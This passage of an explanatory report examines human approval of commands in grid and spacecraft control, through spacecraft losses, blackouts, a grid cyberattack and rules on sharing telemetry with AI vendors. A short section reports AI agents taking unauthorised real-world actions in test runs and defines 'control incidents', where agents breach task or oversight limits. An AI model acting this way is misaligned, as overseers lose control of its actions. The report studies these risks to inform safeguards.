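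The reform would replace approval before execution with something close to a veto window. The difference matters most when a dispatcher is too busy to respond. Currently, if no new solution is approved, plants keep working towards older targets while demand changes. Automatic approval would keep the targets up to date, but could send out a faulty solution that nobody had read.

Carroll's main example of that risk was a 2016 failure at another organisation responsible for balancing supply and demand, where software sent dispatch instructions to power plants automatically. The software sent invalid instructions, and the dispatchers could not override them manually. The area control error reached −3,227 megawatts, and the frequency fell to 59.83 hertz.

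She concluded from this that more automation increases the risk that dispatchers lose track of what is happening, and that well-designed software should let them step in when something goes wrong. The failure supports the second conclusion more directly, because a working override might have limited the damage even if dispatchers didn't approve every solution. PJM's proposed reform would still let dispatchers choose and approve solutions themselves.

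The comparison does not show that dispatch with approval is safer overall, because it covers only one failure and does not count how often automatic dispatch had worked well or how often PJM's dispatchers had approved a bad solution. PJM reports that it met its 99% goal for keeping the area control error within limits in every month of 2025 and in 2026 up to June. But that result also depends on the two-second regulation signal, the power plants and PJM's neighbours, so it cannot be credited to the approval step.

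PJM could test the value of approval more directly. It sometimes runs a modified version of the dispatch program alongside the live one before making a change. If it added automatic approval to the parallel version, engineers could compare each solution the software would have sent with the dispatcher's choice. They could then simulate the cases where the two differed to find out how often the dispatcher had prevented or caused a problem.

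### AI tools that recommend

The newer AI tools for control rooms can handle a far wider range of information than relays or AGC, but they have much less authority. TenneT's GridOptions and eGridGPT, the assistant that Choi and colleagues designed, recommend actions but do not carry them out.

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, has been testing a tool called Genie that is less directly involved in controlling equipment. It helps staff check requests to take power lines and plants out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes the pilot, with data up to July 2025. CAISO planned to let users try the tool by the end of 2025.

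Genie, made by the energy software vendor Open Access Technology International, uses a large language model. It is designed to learn from past requests and operating procedures, flag anomalies in new requests and identify which parts of the grid they affect. It can also recommend next steps. An operator might ask which maintenance requests could limit a particular transmission path the next day, and Genie would cite specific requests and procedures that the operator could look up.

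Genie therefore reads and recommends but does not act. CAISO says that operators will "retain final decision authority". CAISO could technically let every request pass straight into its other systems without human checks, but it warns that inaccurate or incomplete requests could then cause problems in real-time operations.

That warning also applies to mistakes that Genie and its users miss, because CAISO uses the requests in its market operations and reliability studies. Suppose a request gives the wrong end date for work on a line, Genie does not flag it and the operator accepts it. The dispatch software might then plan to send power through the line while it is still out of service. An operator who later reviewed the dispatch would be checking a solution based on the same wrong date.

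For this reason, CAISO should judge the pilot by how many errors get through as well as by how much time it saves. It could put known mistakes into copies of old requests, then compare how many its staff catch with Genie and without it. The result would show whether staff check more carefully with Genie or start to rely on it to check for them.

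## Accidents and incidents involving commands and approvals

Soviet, American and Japanese controllers have each lost a spacecraft after sending it a faulty command or setting. In all three cases, people wrote the command and allowed it to be sent. The Soviet and Japanese teams skipped a test they should have run first, but the American team followed its procedures.

### Phobos 1 and the test that nobody ran

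The Soviet Union launched the Phobos 1 probe towards Mars in July 1988. In late August, its controllers were preparing to move from a station in Crimea to a control centre near Moscow. They sent the probe a large set of commands in advance to cover the break in communications, but the commands were missing one character.

RussianSpaceWeb's *The Fobos mission*, a history of the project, gives one account in which the faulty command was meant to switch on a scientific instrument. Instead, it started a program left over from ground testing, which ended by switching off attitude control, the system that keeps a spacecraft pointing in the right direction. Engineers had run out of time to erase the program before launch.

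The mission's rules required controllers to test commands on the ground before sending them. The prototype system for these tests was not running, and the controllers sent the commands without it. Phobos 1 then drifted until its solar panels no longer faced the Sun. According to The Space Review, the upload took place on 29 August, and a lack of safeguards in the probe's own software was also to blame. The controllers learned of the problem about four days later, when the probe missed a scheduled session on 2 September.

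Controllers never regained contact with Phobos 1. The probe carried an X-ray camera for studying the Sun, which its twin, Phobos 2, did not have. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Solar Study Plan Hindered as Soviet Spacecraft Phobos 1 Loses Contact*, scientists had planned to use the camera that month with a similar one on an American satellite to get the first three-dimensional view of the Sun.

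These accounts come mainly from journalists and Soviet officials, and they differ on whether the missing character was a letter or a digit. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that the head of the institute responsible for the probe blamed the omission. Donald Norman, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, objected to this kind of explanation. He argued that if radio noise had corrupted the command, people would have blamed the engineers for not using an error-detecting code. He considered typing errors just as predictable and thought designers should protect against them too.

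Norman's remedy works for a dropped character, because engineers can design a command language in which a small slip never produces another valid command. It would help less with AI agents, which are more likely to write a correct command that does not suit the situation. Only a test of the command's effects would reveal that mistake.

### Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost contact with its Mars Global Surveyor spacecraft in November 2006, after about ten years of operation. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by a NASA internal review board, traces the loss to an attempt to correct a harmless difference between two numbers.

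The orbiter had two redundant control systems that needed identical settings. In September 2005, operators updated the antenna angle that each system would use in an emergency, but entered the two values with slightly different precision. A later readout of the memory revealed the mismatch. In June 2006, the team sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses. This disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the emergency antenna setting.

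The errors did no harm for five months. Then, on 2 November, they set off a chain of failures:

1. A command to adjust the solar panels drove one of them against its mechanical stop.
2. The onboard software wrongly concluded that the panel was stuck and turned the spacecraft to a protective orientation.
3. This exposed one battery to direct sunlight, and it overheated.
4. The power software mistook the heat for overcharging and cut the battery's charging short on each orbit.
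5. The other battery could not support the full load alone, and both ran down, probably within 12 hours.

The controllers had a 13-minute contact that day. Telemetry showed many alarms but no sign of immediate danger, and the team called in engineers at once. By the next scheduled contact, about two hours later, the normal signal was gone. The corrupted setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth, so the controllers could not see that the battery was overheating. CBS News put the spacecraft's cost at $154 million.

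The board found that the team had followed existing procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. A second person who checked only that the procedures were followed would have approved the June command. Telemetry confirming execution would not have helped either, because the spacecraft did exactly what the command specified. Another memory readout would have been a better test, since an earlier one had exposed a much smaller discrepancy, and the team had five months to perform it.

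A reviewer could also have asked whether the change was necessary. The mismatch had no practical effect, so rejecting the correction would have done almost no harm. Approval screens usually focus attention on whether a command is correct, but for a change to emergency settings, it may be more useful to ask what happens if the command is not sent.

After the loss, the board was considering more thorough reviews of all non-routine changes to stored data, according to NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*. That rule would work only if someone recognised a change as non-routine, and the abstract of NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) describes the upload that led to the loss as a "routine memory load command". A rule covering every write to emergency settings would be harder to misapply, particularly if an AI agent were sorting the commands.

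### Hitomi's thruster settings

The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* gives its cost as $273 million. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), an investigation by Japan's space agency, JAXA, describes how a few wrong signs in a table of numbers contributed to the loss.

The Hitomi satellite carried some of its instruments on a long boom. Extending the boom in orbit changed how the satellite's mass was distributed, so the thrusters needed new settings. On 25 February, JAXA and the company supporting its operations decided to update the settings, although the operating plan did not include this task. An operator at the company calculated them with one program and typed them into another, which needed certain negative values entered as positive ones. The operator was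 doing the task for the first time, had no manual and did not know that these signs had to be changed.

To turn the satellite, the software multiplies the turning force it wants by a coefficient for each thruster, which gives a firing time. It then subtracts the smallest of the four times from all of them to save fuel. JAXA illustrates the error with simplified numbers for a request to turn in the negative direction around one axis:

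| Thruster | Correct time (seconds) | Time with the wrong signs | After the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

With the wrong signs, thrusters 1 and 3 fire instead of 2 and 4 and push the satellite in the opposite direction. The subtraction also hides the mistake, because it turns impossible firing times, such as minus 100 seconds, into ones that look possible. A rule that rejected negative firing times before the subtraction would have caught the error without human judgement.

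The company had a simulator for checking settings. One staff member orally asked another to run it but did not explain that the new thruster settings needed verification, and nobody verified them. JAXA, which was in charge of operations, did not check the preparations and ordered the upload without noticing the omission. An operator uploaded the settings on 28 February.

Two organisations were involved in approving the settings, and neither had tested them. The organisations had not agreed on how to confirm a test result before moving to the next step. An approval screen could have prevented the upload if its "Confirm" button had stayed locked until the simulator returned a satisfactory result, but a screen that showed only the settings and the button would have made little difference.

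The test would very likely have revealed the faulty settings. When JAXA's investigators later simulated the satellite with those settings, it spun faster and faster until the solar panels would have broken off.

#### The last six hours

The settings did no damage until Hitomi used its thrusters, 27 days after the upload. At about 04:10 Japanese time on 26 March, Hitomi's software wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating. The software used the reaction wheels, heavy spinning wheels that turn a satellite, to counter the supposed rotation, which made Hitomi actually rotate at about 22 degrees an hour.

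Hitomi had sensors that could have revealed the mistake. Its star tracker, a camera that works out orientation from the stars, measured the satellite's actual orientation, but the software ignored any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. The designers had also decided not to use the Sun sensor to detect this kind of fault, partly because doing so might interrupt observations unnecessarily.

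The software rejected a correct, independent measurement as inconsistent, which is more troubling than a sensor misleading both an agent and its operator. An organisation that gives its operators separate telemetry for checking an agent's proposals also needs a rule for what to do when the two conflict. If the equipment can safely wait, it would be reasonable to pause the command and ask someone to investigate.

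Ground stations received telemetry showing an abnormal orientation during three passes, starting at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52. The telemetry also showed unusual temperatures on all three passes and low power on the first and third. But the overseas stations were only measuring distance for the mission, and JAXA found that nobody assessed the anomaly. Soon after the third pass, the satellite switched to its thrusters, which accelerated the spin. It broke up at about 10:37.

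People therefore had almost five hours to respond after the first abnormal telemetry, but only 38 minutes of contact over three passes. They had a better chance earlier, during the long delay before the thrusters fired. An operating organisation can check emergency settings again after approving and uploading them, because the equipment may not use them for weeks. It could test everything stored on board in a simulator after each upload, without a deadline.

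Under JAXA's new rule, controllers should generally use only settings verified before launch, and must first test any others on a simulator or something comparable. JPL ran a similar test on Claude's Mars routes. Such testing is one of the few safeguards that work equally well whether a person or an AI agent wrote the command.

### The 2003 blackout and the missing alarms

The worst grid failures often involve commands that operators did not give. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that alarm software had failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators did not notice for more than an hour. During that time, several high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped. Neighbouring organisations telephoned about signs of trouble, but the operators did not recognise how serious the situation was.

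The task force concluded that disconnecting some customers around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider collapse, but FirstEnergy's operators never gave that command. They had the authority and enough time to do so, but no clear sign that it was needed.

As with Remote Agent's missing engine command, operators had nothing to approve. An AI agent that relied on the same alarms might also have proposed nothing, and an empty approval screen would have suggested that nothing was wrong. Control room software therefore needs to show whether its alarms and agents are working, for example by sending a test alarm every minute and warning the operator when one doesn't arrive.

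### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Operators in Spain had far less time during the 2025 blackout. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power, for as long as 16 hours in parts of Spain.

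Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy to customers. Shunt reactors, large coils connected to the grid, lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Spain's operators switched them on and off manually.

In the half hour before the blackout, power flows across the grid oscillated twice. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which worked but also raised the voltage. They had disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The next 90 seconds went as follows:

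| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points on the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 megawatts disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
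| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first of these losses, and another 22 seconds before the two countries began to lose synchronism. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that the operators could not connect the remaining shunt reactors in time because manual switching took too long. The delay came from the time operators needed to decide and act, so requiring a colleague's approval would only have lengthened it.

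#### Which controls were manual

Most of the other important controls were automatic, but several of them made the problem worse or could not solve it:

| Control in Spain | Manual or automatic | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors and capacitors | Manual | Operators had no time to connect the remaining reactors |
| Reactive power from renewable plants | Automatic, in a fixed ratio to output | The plants did not respond to changes in voltage |
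| Protection at power plants | Automatic | Many settings differed from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs |
| Emergency load shedding | Automatic | It activated but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage |

Because the ratio was fixed, solar farms absorbed less reactive power when their output fell, which pushed the voltage up even if the grid needed them to absorb more. For example, a farm that produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 megavars, the unit of reactive power, would absorb only 10 megavars if its output fell to 50 megawatts. Large conventional plants should have helped to control the voltage, but some did not supply the reactive power expected of them.

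The expert panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, which is sensible when there is less than a minute to act. But the blackout is mixed evidence for automation over people, because automatic disconnections drove the cascade and some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated.

Spain's voltage limits also left little margin for error. Its 400-kilovolt grid could operate at up to 435 kilovolts, while power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Operators could therefore keep the grid within its limit and still be close to losing power plants. An AI agent's pre-authorised limits could conflict with equipment protection settings in the same way if different teams set them.

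The operators' commands to damp the oscillations would probably have passed a careful review, because they solved the immediate problem and the voltage remained within its permitted range afterwards. A reviewer who had seen a prediction of the remaining capacity to absorb reactive power might have asked for more shunt reactors at the same time. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of this kind could have prevented the cascade. Operators can arrange such reserves in advance, when they have time to think.

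ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, so automatic shunt reactors alone might not have prevented it.

### When an attacker has the operator's access

An approval step also relies on the person giving approval being the operator. In December 2015, attackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers remotely, cutting power to roughly 225,000 customers. Staff restored service within hours, largely by operating equipment by hand at substations.

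Neither a "Confirm" button nor select-before-operate would have stopped an attacker who could already control an operator's screen, because the attacker could have clicked the button, or selected a breaker and then issued the command to open it. The single-use approval tokens in the Greek digital twin stop an agent from approving its own proposals, but an intruder who had taken over the operator's session could approve those proposals, and the system would record the approval as valid.

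For the most hazardous commands, an operating organisation could require a second person to approve the command on a separate device, with separate credentials. An attacker would then have to compromise both devices. The extra step takes time, so it suits planned switching better than emergencies. It also has to cover every route to the equipment, including any that lets a vendor switch it off remotely, because an attacker would look for a route that needs no approval.

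The Ukrainian utilities recovered because their staff could still work without the compromised systems. An organisation that automates its control room needs to keep that ability, even if staff rarely use it.

### AI agents and the public record

None of these accidents involved an AI agent. The Remote Agent fault on Deep Space 1 is a closer parallel, but the probe survived it. In other documented cases, ordinary grid software sent invalid instructions to power plants.

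Public records are weak evidence of whether an AI agent has ever sent a harmful command to a spacecraft, launch system or power grid. The OECD's AI incident monitor relies on international news reports, which the OECD acknowledges capture only part of what happens, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. A bad command that an operator rejected would be unlikely to appear in the news.

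In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute found no resulting harm. The results support enforcing approval outside the agent, because an agent that can exceed its assigned task might also ignore an instruction to ask before acting.

The consulting firm Gartner has forecast that a misconfigured AI system could shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster thinks the cause could be a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script or a small miscalculation, Voice&Data reports. These causes resemble the errors that destroyed Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor. Gartner's recommendations include testing configuration changes on a digital twin before using them.

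### The bad commands that operators stopped

The catch rate cannot be calculated from accident reports, because investigators rarely study a command that someone stopped. The three spacecraft losses involved three harmful uploads that no one stopped. If controllers on comparable missions had stopped 27 others, the catch rate would be 90%, but the accident reports would be the same if they had stopped only three and the rate were 50%.

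The reports also contain little information about how often people skip a check without consequences. JAXA established that nobody had tested Hitomi's thruster settings, but its findings do not show how many other satellite teams have skipped a similar test without harm. Skipping a check may have been common practice even when it looks reckless after a loss.

Better records of near misses would help. Norman recommends the approach used in US aviation, where people can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA. Staff may call the sender to check the details. They then return the part of the form that identifies the sender and remove other identifying information. NASA has no power to regulate airlines, and the sender's supervisors never see the report. Norman says similar schemes in other industries failed because the reports went through managers, who had reasons to tone them down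 or think badly of the sender.

The controller who made the Phobos 1 error eventually found it himself and was then excluded from the mission's later operations. Treating a controller this way discourages others from admitting that they almost approved a bad command.

In October 2026, US agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents", a step towards common records for AI. These incidents are significant actions by a highly capable agent that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. Eurasia Review proposes recording the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, how people detected and contained the problem, and any effects on others.

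That would help in investigating individual failures, but it would not show what share of harmful commands operators catch. A harmful command can fall entirely within an agent's assignment. For example, an agent asked to relieve an overloaded line might pick the wrong breaker. To measure how well approval works, an operating organisation would need to log every proposed command and the operator's decision, then test a random sample of both accepted and rejected commands in a simulator. The sample would also show how many good commands operators had refused.

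## What telemetry operators may share with vendors

An AI agent needs telemetry to propose useful commands, so if a vendor hosts the agent, the operator has to share some telemetry with the vendor. No single law determines what the operator may share. The rules depend on who owns the information and on whether it could help someone break into a grid control system or copy a controlled space technology. The connection matters too, because a link that sends readings to a vendor may also let the vendor send commands back.

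### Why telemetry is sensitive

An outsider can learn very little from one voltage reading, but a year of readings from the same substation could show when its transformers run closest to their limits and how long staff take to respond to a fault. An attacker could use this to choose a time and place. Telemetry can also expose business secrets. A power plant's output drops when a unit breaks down, and a trader who sees this before the rest of the market can profit from it. A factory's electricity use can reveal how much it is producing.

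Centralising operational data creates a further risk, CISA warns, because attackers can use it to plan attacks with a more targeted effect on the equipment.

Telemetry also becomes harder to remove if the vendor trains a model on it. A model that only reads telemetry to answer a question does not normally change, and the vendor can delete the input and any logs afterwards. Training changes the numbers inside the model, so deleting the original file no longer removes the telemetry's influence. CISA cautions that a model may store such data statistically for longer than the organisation intended.

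It is uncertain how much training data an outsider could recover from a model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce more than 600 passages from its training text, some containing people's contact details. Constantly changing voltages are probably harder to recover than a substation name that appears in thousands of alarms, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that training makes data anonymous.

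### The 2025 guidance on data and vendors

The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies separates two kinds of operational technology data. Engineering configuration data includes network diagrams, equipment lists and the logic that controllers follow. The agencies say it has "enduring value" and is highly valuable to attackers, since a diagram may stay accurate for decades. Measurements such as voltage, temperature and pressure are "ephemeral", but they still reveal patterns of activity, and training an AI model on them can make them last. A utility that shares only measurements still needs to control how long the vendor keeps them.

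The agencies advise operating organisations not to share sensitive data with models that outside parties host or control. Where they do use a vendor, the guidance suggests negotiating over several points:

- whether the vendor may train AI on the organisation's data
- where the vendor stores the data, how the data travels and how the vendor encrypts it
- where the vendor hosts its models
- whether the product can work on the organisation's premises, or without a constant internet connection
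- whether the vendor will report signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action

A vendor's home country also matters, because a foreign government may be able to order the company to act against its customer's interests.

CISA prefers "push-based" connections, in which a computer inside the OT network selects the data and sends a copy to an outside server, where the AI tool reads it. The tool never logs in to the OT network, so an attacker who takes over the tool does not gain a standing route to the equipment. The strictest version uses a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction. A "read-only" vendor account on a two-way link relies on correctly set permissions.

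### Protected information on the North American grid

All of that is voluntary, but NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are binding. They protect BES Cyber System Information (BCSI). The bulk electric system (BES) is broadly the high-voltage grid, and its cyber systems are the computers that control it.

NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) describes BES Cyber System Information (BCSI) as information that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to those systems or threaten their security. Examples include collections of network addresses and maps of the control network. The definition excludes individual pieces of information that are harmless by themselves, such as a device's name or a single IP address without context. Most ordinary grid measurements also fall outside it because they would not help someone break into those systems.

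For control systems that NERC rates as high or medium impact, CIP-011 requires utilities to identify BCSI and protect its confidentiality. CIP-004 requires them to authorise access to it, check that access and revoke it when necessary. A person counts as having access only if they can "obtain and use" the information. A cloud company's technician who can copy an encrypted file but has no key therefore does not have access.

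Cloud storage is fairly straightforward if the utility keeps the encryption keys. NERC's *Usage of Cloud Solutions for BES Cyber System Information (BCSI)* (2023) says that a utility could show auditors a contract and a diagram to prove that the keys are not in the cloud with the data. If the vendor holds the keys, the utility may need alerts for unauthorised use.

An AI model is harder to handle because the data usually has to be decrypted before the model can process it. The utility then needs to know which vendor employees could see the decrypted text, including administrators, legal staff with search tools and anyone with an emergency account. The utility remains responsible for compliance whatever the vendor does. Energy Central, an industry website, describes an organisation that used cloud software to control entry to its buildings but had no written agreement on who was responsible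 for which security controls. It could not demonstrate compliance with two CIP standards.

US law also protects critical energy infrastructure information (CEII), which means detailed engineering or design information, beyond a facility's general location, that could help someone plan an attack. The federal rules mainly govern information that companies give to agencies such as FERC, and anyone who obtains it from an agency normally signs a non-disclosure agreement. A utility's own diagram does not become CEII merely because it is sensitive. But a utility that received a neighbour's grid model under such an agreement would have to check the terms before sharing it with an AI vendor.

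#### Vendor connections and purchases

CIP-005 requires utilities to be able to detect and cut a vendor's remote connection to a high- or medium-impact system. Since 1 April 2026, CIP-003-9 has imposed similar duties on low-impact systems, which include many solar, wind and battery sites.

pv magazine USA's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026) reports that some operating organisations could not say with confidence whether a vendor was connected at a given moment. Some connections ran through permanent tunnels or firewall rules that nobody had reviewed since the site opened. The new duties cover two-way access and exclude one-way data flows, so a push-based design also reduces the compliance work.

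A later version, CIP-003-11, adds protection for remote users' passwords and detection of malicious communications at low-impact sites. FERC approved it in March 2026, according to GovInfo (2026), the US government's publishing service.

CIP-013, which covers purchasing, requires utilities to have a plan for cyber risks from suppliers to their high- and medium-impact systems. The plan must include how vendors will report security incidents and disclose vulnerabilities. The standard does not cover the actual contract terms, so a utility can comply even if a vendor refuses a clause the utility requested. NERC was redrafting its supply chain requirements in May 2026, according to an outreach presentation it gave to utilities (NERC, 2026).

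None of these standards directly forbids a vendor from training a model on ordinary voltage readings. A utility that wants to prevent this has to prohibit it in the contract.

#### Control systems in the cloud

Sharing information with a cloud service is different from running a control system there. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* explains that no CIP requirement expressly forbids high- or medium-impact control systems in the cloud, but utilities in effect cannot run them there. The standards require evidence about particular devices, and a cloud customer usually cannot identify the physical machine running its software.

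NERC is drafting a parallel "100 series" of standards to solve this. Folkerth (2026), a member of the drafting team, says in the presentation *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that utilities could keep the existing standards for systems with no cloud component but would have to use the new ones for systems with one. The new standards would set objectives, and each utility would write a security plan showing how it meets them.

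NERC took informal comments on the first four drafts from 8 July to 21 August 2026, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026). The team had hoped to begin balloting in September, but Alrich reports in a blog post on the drafts, *Back to the "Definitions Wars"?*, that balloting will not begin before early 2027. He thinks the standards are unlikely to take effect before 2030. He also objects that the drafts rely on the undefined terms "cyber service" and "system", which utilities and auditors could interpret differently.

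A utility that only wants a cloud tool to read BCSI does not need to wait for the new series, because the existing CIP-004 and CIP-011 already allow this. The need to wait depends on whether the tool has a real-time effect on the grid.

On 1 December 2026 the US Department of Energy published voluntary guidance on using cloud services for operational technology. Miller (2026), in *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*, praises the guidance's detail and suggests giving its lists of provider controls to vendors during procurement. The guidance includes a formal decision on whether to use cloud services. According to its disclaimer, it is not for regulatory use, so it does not settle how the CIP standards apply.

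### Sorting alarms in the cloud

Suppose a utility with a medium-impact control system wants a cloud-hosted agent to sort its alarms so operators see the most urgent first. Each raw alarm contains the time, the substation, a breaker position, a voltage reading and the IP address of the device that sent it. The vendor also asks for a diagram of the control network.

| Data | Likely status | What the utility could send |
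|---|---|---|
| Voltage readings | Not BCSI by themselves | The readings, with codes in place of substation names |
| Breaker status | Usually not BCSI, but may be confidential market information | Open or closed, with coded names and limits on who may see it |
| Diagram of the control network | BCSI | Nothing, because sorting alarms does not require it |
| Device addresses | One address without context is not BCSI, but a collection is | A code for each device, with the key to the codes kept on site |

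The utility has to classify the whole feed as well as each item. One alarm reveals only one address, but at 500 alarms a day the vendor would soon hold a large collection of addresses, each linked to a substation and a type of equipment. The utility can avoid this by replacing the addresses with codes before the data leaves, and the agent can still recognise that five alarms came from the same device.

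FERC's rules of conduct forbid a transmission company to pass non-public information about its grid, which can include breaker status, to its own electricity traders, directly or through an outsider. A vendor that receives breaker status and also sells forecasts to those traders could pass it on, so the contract should keep the two services separate.

The word "diagram" can also cause confusion. In the CIP definition, it refers to the layout of the computer network. An electrical diagram, which shows how lines and breakers connect, may not be BCSI but can still be highly sensitive. The agent may need some of it to recognise that one fault caused a dozen alarms. The utility could instead send a short list of which coded breakers are next to each other, but someone could still work out which substation is which by matching the coded alarms to public reports of power cuts.

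A reasonable contract would let the vendor use the data only to sort this utility's alarms, forbid training on it and require the vendor to delete it after a set period, such as 30 days. The vendor should also name the countries where it processes the data, report any breach and give notice before changing the model. If the vendor insists on real addresses or the network diagram, the utility can share them, but only under its full BCSI programme.

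The sorted list then has to get back to the control room, but it cannot return through the data diode, which is one-way. The utility could show the list on a separate screen that is not connected to the SCADA system, which operators would still use to issue commands.

#### When the sorter becomes part of the control system

The utility also has to classify the agent. Under the CIP definition, a device is part of a protected control system if its failure or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. An agent that only suggests an order for alarms probably does not meet this test, but one that hides alarms it rates as unimportant might, judging by FirstEnergy's missing alarms in 2003.

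Keeping the old alarm list as a backup would not clearly solve this, because under the definition, utilities must ignore redundancy when they judge the harm. The stronger argument is that operators do not rely on the agent to do their jobs. That may be true in the first month but no longer true after a year if staff stop reading the original list. The utility would then have a protected control system in the cloud without having decided to put one there.

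### Export rules for spacecraft and rockets

US export rules can restrict who sees information about spacecraft and launch vehicles, even if it never leaves the country. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, including most launch vehicles. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most commercial satellites. Both control technical information about these items, such as what an engineer would need to build or repair one.

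Most routine satellite telemetry is outside these controls. Both sets of rules exclude data sent to or from a spacecraft if it is limited to the spacecraft's health, status, measurements or raw sensor output. Their examples include temperatures, battery charge, position and responses to commands. Converting the raw signal into readable units does not by itself bring it under the controls. A satellite company could therefore usually let an AI vendor read a series of battery voltages, unless the data is classified or a customer's contract forbids it.

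But an agent that diagnoses faults needs more than voltage readings. Campanelli and Hiebl's agent also searched written procedures, and a company might add a circuit diagram or a report on an earlier failure. All of these can contain controlled technical data, as can source code and some commands. When a company clears its telemetry for sharing, that clearance doesn't cover the other material its engineers might paste into the same chat window.

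Launch companies have less freedom to share telemetry, because the exclusion is for spacecraft. Measurements of a rocket engine's pressure and vibration can reveal how well a design works, and much of the technology is similar to missile technology. Analysis of the measurements can be as sensitive as the measurements themselves. In 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million to settle US charges over help given to China after failed rocket launches in 1995 and 1996.

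#### Foreign staff and encrypted data

Under both sets of rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Permanent residents and some refugees do not count as foreign persons. If an engineer on a work visa at an AI company in California investigates an error by opening a customer's log that contains controlled data, the customer may have needed a licence. The State Department has said that potential access alone is not a release, but a company would struggle to rely on this if it did not know who had opened its logs.

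Under both sets of rules, sending or storing unclassified technical data abroad is not an export if the data has strong end-to-end encryption and the sender does not intentionally store it in certain countries, including China and Russia. End-to-end encryption means that the data stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt it.

This suits a company that stores its own files on someone else's servers, but it does not readily suit a hosted language model, which has to read the data. If the vendor is a third party, giving its model the key breaks the condition. If the vendor is the intended recipient, encryption protects the data on the way, but the usual export rules apply to any vendor employee who then sees it. The same difficulty arises under CIP-004, where vendor staff count as having no access to encrypted data only while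 they cannot use it.

A practical solution is to use a service that runs only on computers in the United States and that only US persons can administer. Some cloud companies sell such services, though these may offer fewer models or get new ones later. A company can also keep controlled documents out of the hosted tool and send it only housekeeping telemetry.

### Who may use the data afterwards

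Federal agencies have a clearer rule than private utilities on whether vendors may train AI on their data. A 2025 White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum, M-25-22, requires agencies' AI contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public government data, or a model's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The rule covers an agency such as NASA when it buys an AI service, but not a private launch company or utility buying one for itself. A utility could copy the clause into its own contracts.

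When a defence contractor puts certain sensitive but unclassified government information in a vendor's cloud, the vendor must also meet security requirements equivalent to the federal government's "moderate" level. A vendor could meet these requirements and still want to train on the data, so the contractor needs terms covering both security and training.

The EU Data Act has applied since September 2025 and covers connected products such as wind turbines and inverters (devices that convert power from solar panels and batteries for the grid). A manufacturer may use a product's non-personal data only under a contract with the user. It may not use the data to learn about the user's finances or production methods in ways that could undermine the user's commercial position. The limits on passing the data to other companies are similarly strict.

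The Act also lets a wind farm tell a turbine's manufacturer to give the turbine's data to another company, such as an independent maintenance firm or an AI vendor, which may use it only for the purposes agreed with the wind farm. However, a manufacturer can put broad permissions in its standard contract, which a large utility can negotiate but the owner of a small solar farm may just sign. The Act makes some unfair terms unenforceable, though the owner would have to recognise and challenge them.

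### When a data link also carries commands

Many manufacturers connect inverters to the internet so that owners can see how much power the inverters produce and technicians can find faults. The same connection often lets the manufacturer change settings or switch the inverter off.

In November 2024, inverters in the United States and elsewhere were disabled remotely from China. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the incident led to a commercial dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and the US supplier Sol-Ark. Reuters could not determine how many inverters were disabled or how much this disrupted power grids. The case shows that a vendor's control over installed equipment can cause problems even when no one hacks it.

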